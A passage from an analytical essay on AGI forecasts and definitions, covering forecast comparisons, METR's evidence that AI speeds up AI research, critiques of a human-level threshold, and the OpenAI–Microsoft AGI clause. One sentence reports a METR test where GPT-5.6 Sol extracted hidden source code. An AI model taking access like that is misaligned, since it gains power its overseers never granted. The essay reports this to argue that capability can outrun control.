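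According to the RAND report, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. The report doesn't specify which Metaculus question it used, though the harder one seems more likely. It also describes Metaculus's conditions as less demanding than many definitions of AGI. That description fits the exam, but a system that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't build the car. Requiring all four conditions also delays the date. If each had an 80% chance of being met by 2030, and the four were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be 41% (0.8⁴).

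The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of two other kinds of AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks, which the group also describes as automating all white-collar work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. It gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

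The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 the same month, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

| Forecast | Event | Human comparator | Tasks | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | HLMI | Human workers | Every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | Human workers | Every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
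| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | A "technology of the century" | None | Effects on society | By 2040 (median expert) |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | General AI | Human judges and fixed scores | Conversation, a model car, exam questions, programming | About 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | The best AI researchers | AI research | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top experts | Virtually all tasks, in practice white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
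| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | Not fixed by the phrase | Not fixed by the phrase | About 2028 |

The 2027 and 2047 dates are less contradictory than they look. HLMI covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so AI could beat top experts at white-collar work years before it meets that definition. Much of the remaining difference comes from when people made the forecasts, since the 2023 respondents had not seen the models of 2026.

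Forecasts of AI's effects can differ even more from forecasts of its abilities. The RAND report gives the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and points out that both could be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so the delay for AI may be shorter.

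### Disagreement about pace

Two people can forecast the same date for AGI while disagreeing about what it is and how fast AI is improving. Suppose both put today's AI at 60 on some scale of ability. One expects it to gain 10 points a year and defines AGI as 100, while the other expects 5 points a year and defines it as 80. Both forecast AGI in four years. If they agreed to define AGI as 80, the first would forecast two years and the second four, and the difference would come entirely from the rates of progress they expect.

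Some current disagreements are of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher but puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' slower dates, but it doesn't show that the fastest forecasts of future events are right.

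*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised the figure to about 75%.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The group gave much earlier dates in November mainly because of a study of Anthropic by METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR tracked an index that combines many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards.

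The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR concluded that growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI's contribution alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. They add 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, to the original pace of 1, which gives 1.72. With the same 80% share, METR's widest range would give 1.08 to 2.52, and the low end would hardly justify a dramatic change of forecast.

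Speeding up progress by 1.7 times is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Suppose people's work takes up half the time in a research project, and waiting for experiments takes up the other half. If people worked 1.7 times as fast, the project would speed up by only about 1.26 times. To speed up the whole project by 1.7 times, they would have to work almost six times as fast.

Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had assigned less than a 4% chance to so large an acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the model's scenarios that matched METR's estimate. In half of these, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations that don't rely on the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These deserve more weight, because a model that assigned the present so low a probability may also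 be wrong about what comes next. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the model failed "highly preliminary".

METR's finding is stronger evidence for the narrower of the two events. Faster gains on tests with checkable answers are direct evidence about progress in coding and some parts of AI research. They are much weaker evidence that AI will soon beat top experts at work that is hard to check, such as managing a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

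### Narrower milestones

Many forecasters now predict narrower events instead of AGI because a date is hard to interpret without knowing what it refers to. For example, Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what such a system would do before judging the prediction. Its answer included automating virtually all AI research, as well as the scientific work that people can do remotely in most fields.

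Narrower events can also be more useful. In an earlier essay, Todd recommends tracking AI that can automate AI research, because it could speed up progress before AI can do most other jobs. He also discusses "transformative AI", which changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. That definition would include a system that was brilliant at science but couldn't do most jobs, but it doesn't specify which abilities would make AI transformative.

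A narrow milestone can still be ambiguous. Todd describes a Superhuman AI Researcher as able to "fully automate" AI research, which is a stronger condition than a company preferring an AI team to a human one. Suppose the best human researchers could make 1 unit of progress a month without AI, AI could make 1.2 without people, and the two together could make 5. The company would prefer AI alone to people alone, so the milestone would be met by that test. But if the company dismissed its researchers, its progress would fall by 76%.

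These milestones also have no obvious measurement. The AI Futures Project's earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, arrives when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had been using METR's time horizons to predict this date, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knew what task length corresponded to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite length did. They added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

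The biggest drawback of forecasting only when AI could take over AI research is that the forecast covers one kind of work. AI could reach that point without being able to care for a patient or run a restaurant, so the date is of little use for predicting what will happen to most people's jobs. A government planning for unemployment would learn more from separate forecasts for office work, care and manual trades.

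The choice of milestone also depends on how people expect progress to happen. Automated AI research is the natural milestone for people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly. Todd notes that people who expect progress to depend more on revenue and computing power would want a different milestone, such as AI that a company could use for almost any remote job.

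## Whether a single human-level threshold makes sense

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, but they mostly agree that there is some point at which it does. Critics doubt that such a point exists, arguing that the term is too vague to mark one, that AI passes people at different tasks in different years, that any list of tasks reflects somebody's values, and that nothing special would happen when AI crossed the line. Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is fully general, but these objections don't depend on that claim.

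### No sharp line

Suppose an AI system learns one new task a day, out of the thousands that people do at work. It wouldn't make sense to pick one day as the day it became AGI. Philosophers call a word with borderline cases like this vague. "Tall" and "city" are vague too, and people use them without much trouble. When a decision needs a sharp line, a legislature can draw one. People mature gradually, but a voting age of 18 works because officials can check a birth date.

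A vague word can still give a direction. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares aiming for AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. The destination is clear from the other side of the country, but a driver who has nearly arrived may find it hard to say whether the next town is part of the Bay Area.

In *The term AGI is almost useless*, the policy researcher Helen Toner compares the concept to a cloud, which has a definite place in the sky only when seen from far away. She thinks the term was useful in the early 2000s, as a contrast with the narrow AI of the time. Today's best systems meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others. Toner imagines three people discussing AGI. One means OpenAI's o3 with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a conscious machine that works like a brain.

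Her example is about ambiguity, which is a worse problem than vagueness. Two drivers who disagree about where the Bay Area ends can still share a car. If one is going to Napa and the other to San Jose, at opposite ends of the area, they can share it across Nevada but will eventually need different exits. Irving's comparison is therefore a good defence of AGI as a long-range direction, but it works less well for the term now that some systems are close enough for the differences to matter.

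### Many crossings

Toner points out that the differences between definitions of AGI would matter much less if AI had improved evenly, like a child progressing from preschool to a PhD, because a system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. AI has instead improved unevenly, so it meets them years apart.

Suppose AI passes the typical adult at writing in 2023, mathematics in 2024, programming in 2025, long-term memory in 2030 and roof repair in 2038. If "human-level" means better at most of the five, AI reached it in 2025. If only the lowest score counts, AI reaches it in 2038. Either rule gives a definite date, so a system with uneven abilities can still reach human level at a particular time. If AI eventually passes people at everything on a fixed list, there must be a date when it passes them at the last remaining item.

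The last crossing may not be very interesting, though. By 2038 the system in the example would have written better than the typical adult for 15 years. It would probably be far better than people at most things by the time it caught up at the last one, so "human-level" would be a misleading description. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society long before it matches people in every respect.

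*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, defends comparing minds on a single scale. It borrows a joke from a paper that "proved" no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions, and a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is neither clearly larger nor clearly smaller than a person. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

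A jet is longer, taller and heavier than a person, so it is larger however one weighs the dimensions. This is a good argument that "superintelligence" can have a clear meaning, since a machine that was better than people at everything would be more intelligent by any weighting. The argument gives little support to a human-level threshold, because a machine near that threshold is better than people at some things and worse at others, as Mozart and Einstein were compared with each other. Whether it counts as human-level then depends on how the abilities are weighted.

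### Relative to which tasks?

In January 2026, Angshul Majumdar tried to prove this dependence on weighting mathematically. *The Relativity of AGI* defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task coming up, a performance measure, and a budget for resources such as computing and time. An agent must satisfy nine axioms. The simplest, breadth, requires the agent to reach a pass mark on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Other axioms require that experience with some tasks improve performance on new ones, and that the agent's confidence match its success rate.

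Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, and builds a distribution from each task alone. This proves the theorem as stated, but nobody would use a single task to test generality, and the proof doesn't show that two broad, sensible distributions would give different results. They could, for example if one were mostly office work and the other mostly manual work. That wouldn't by itself make "AGI" meaningless, just as "good driver" is a meaningful term even though whether someone is a good driver depends on the roads.

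Majumdar's second theorem concerns fragility. He writes that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop an agent from being AGI, but his proof needs a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the tolerated rate is 5% and an agent never fails on the original tasks. To make it fail the breadth requirement, a tester has to give more than 5% of the total weight to tasks it can't do. If the agent already failed 4% of the time, a change of about 1% would be enough. An arbitrarily small change can disqualify only an agent exactly at the limit, just as an arbitrarily small deduction would fail only a student who scored exactly the pass mark in an exam.

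Another theorem is supposed to show that an agent is not robust if some permitted change to the tasks sometimes lowers its performance by more than an allowed amount. The proof works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero. If the change lowers performance by too much on 1% of tasks and the tolerated rate is 5%, the agent still counts as robust.

The most ambitious result, from Majumdar, is that no program can reliably certify AGI, including one that an agent runs on itself. He concludes that AI can't improve itself by checking that each new version is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has some particular kind of behaviour. The theorem depends on programs being able to run forever. Majumdar's agents have limited time and computing, so a tester could run an agent on every task in a finite list and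 count the failures.

A tester could sample tasks at random from an endless supply. An agent that fails at least 5% of the time has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at 100 random tasks in a row (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). Passing this test wouldn't prove that an agent's failure rate is below 5%, but a company that uses AI to build better AI needs only good evidence that the new version is better.

Majumdar also calls it a "category error" to predict when AGI will arrive, because no threshold holds for every distribution. A forecast that doesn't specify any tasks is incomplete, but forecasters can specify them, as Metaculus does. The relativity argument therefore shows only that anyone who sets a threshold must choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

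### Whose tasks count

Choosing how much each task counts toward the threshold is partly choosing whom AI should serve. Suppose a company can use a year of computing either to draft contracts in English or to give medical advice in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Drafting contracts brings the company closer to AGI if tasks are weighted by wages, but giving medical advice brings it closer if they are weighted by the number of people who can't see a doctor.

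Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is presenting a goal as purely scientific when it depends on social and ethical choices, and their example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure. The criticism fits, because the choice of reference machine determines which environments get the most weight in the measure.

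Another trap is "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work programmers create for later by taking shortcuts. Someone developing a tool to read X-rays has to decide early which mistakes are tolerable, while the developer of a general assistant can leave that to its users. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of input data and the ability to surprise people. They also warn that incentives or luck can determine which goals a field adopts. For example, researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules.

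Supporters of a shared goal can reply that it helps scattered researchers find and build on one another's work. According to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Goertzel wanted the term partly to organise a new intellectual community. A shared goal can also justify investment in general methods that would be too expensive for any single application. Separate teams working on translation and coding, for example, might never have built a language model that does both.

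Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong agreement on a goal can be crucial, as in responding to climate change, but they don't think AI research should start by assuming that it needs a shared goal. They also doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough to avoid the traps, because the term is already so hyped that people can use it to demand more money and power, however carefully researchers define it. They would prefer to spread computing resources more evenly over many specific goals.

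Coordination also works less well when people mean different things by the goal, as they increasingly do with AGI. If the field still wants a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague. It doesn't settle conflicts between, for example, the needs of a lawyer who wants a contract and those of a patient who speaks Hausa. They propose democratic procedures to settle such conflicts, and those would help, but people could use the same procedures to choose the tasks in a definition of AGI. Their argument against making AGI the goal of the whole field is strong, but it is much weaker against a definition with openly stated tasks and weights that other people can dispute.

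### Whether anything follows

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reaching even an agreed threshold would not be a milestone, because they expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate effect. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where a nuclear explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the weapons changed world politics almost at once.

Their main reason is that they expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work before a technology changes an economy. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. For the same reason, they think it would matter little which country reached AGI first. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6–12 months behind American ones, a small gap if adoption takes decades.

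Kapoor and Narayanan also separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how much it can change in the world. Power depends on what people allow. An AI might be able to design better medical experiments than any human researcher, but it couldn't replace researchers if nobody let it experiment on patients. They conclude that no level of capability makes loss of human control inevitable.

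The distinction between an AI's capability and its power is useful, but a capable AI can gain power that nobody meant to give it. In one of METR's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol used its skill at finding faults to extract hidden source code. People's control over an AI's power therefore depends partly on whether they can anticipate what it can do.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about adoption, arguing that the boldest users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, often without any formal decision by their hospitals. It considers governments, armed forces and AI companies the most important users, so it thinks slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent AI from speeding up AI research. The group expects progress to be continuous but very fast.

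Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI research can speed up so much, because of limits like computing costs and the need for real-world data. They admit they could be wrong, in which case the effects might include some sudden changes, so they want early warning systems for AI that improves itself. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't track this ability, so AI could meet one long before or long after it can improve itself.

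The two sides disagree about whether automating AI research would be a turning point, but neither side's argument depends on AGI being one. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before supports the AI Futures Project's view of what can happen inside an AI company. It is much weaker evidence about how fast hospitals or building firms will change.

The speed of that wider change depends partly on how well skills transfer. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can spread. Ajeya Cotra asks whether better models could instead apply skills learned in areas where data is easy to collect. If they could, each organisation would need much less time to train a model on its own work.

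Toner recommends that people name the specific milestone they expect to cause a change. Besides automated AI research, her examples include AI as adaptable as people, which might cause permanent job losses, and AI that could supply its own energy and chips, which would no longer need people.

Some proposals for limiting AI also use several thresholds. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up. Such limits would have consequences even without an abrupt change in the technology, because the companies would have agreed to act on them.

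### The AGI clause

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2025 that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. One large exception at the time was OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which gave Microsoft rights that depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI later said that the six members of its non-profit board would decide when a system had reached AGI, meaning that it outperformed humans at most economically valuable work (VentureBeat, 2023, *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*). Microsoft's licence would not cover that system. According to The Decoder, this exclusion was originally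 meant to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use.

*OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI could regain control of its technology by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft had good reason to delay the declaration. The charter defines AGI so loosely that the two companies could easily have disagreed about whether it had been reached.

The Information reported in December 2024 that an unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft added a profit threshold for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder described this as an extra condition on top of outperforming people at work. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the condition probably protected Microsoft's rights for years.

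Somebody would still have had to estimate whether a system met the $100 billion condition, because it concerned the ability to generate profits, even though a sum of money seems more precise than "most economically valuable work". Profits also depend on competitors. If a rival gave away an equally good model, OpenAI's system could lose the ability to earn $100 billion without changing.

When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). Much less now depended on the verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would still end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came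 first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

Siegler called the earlier arrangement a huge conflict of interest, but doubted that experts could settle the meaning of a term that the companies couldn't define. The announcement didn't include the panel members' names or the test they would apply. One question in the audit that Aguilera Briones proposes is who certifies a verdict. The panel was an improvement on that point, because OpenAI could no longer certify its own success. But the definition was still part of a private contract between two companies that stood to gain or lose from the verdict.

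In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they announced terms that depended on neither. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) committed to sharing revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison took this to mean that the clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

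| Period | Who decided | Test | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As OpenAI described it in 2023 | OpenAI's board | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's licence to the new system |
| 2023 agreement, as reported in 2024 | OpenAI's board | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits, perhaps as well as the work test | Microsoft's licence to the new system |
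| From October 2025 | OpenAI, with a panel to verify | Not published | Exclusivity, revenue payments and some research rights |
| From April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

The changes suggest that the charter's definition was too loose to settle a dispute over money. The companies added a profit figure, then a panel, and finally replaced the remaining conditions with fixed dates and a cap. The changes are weaker evidence against AGI as a research goal, since a goal can guide engineers without being precise enough for a court. The companies also had ordinary commercial reasons for a new deal, such as OpenAI's gaining the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

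The clause also never tested whether people could agree that a system was AGI. OpenAI made no formal declaration while the clause was in force, so the panel never had a case to judge.
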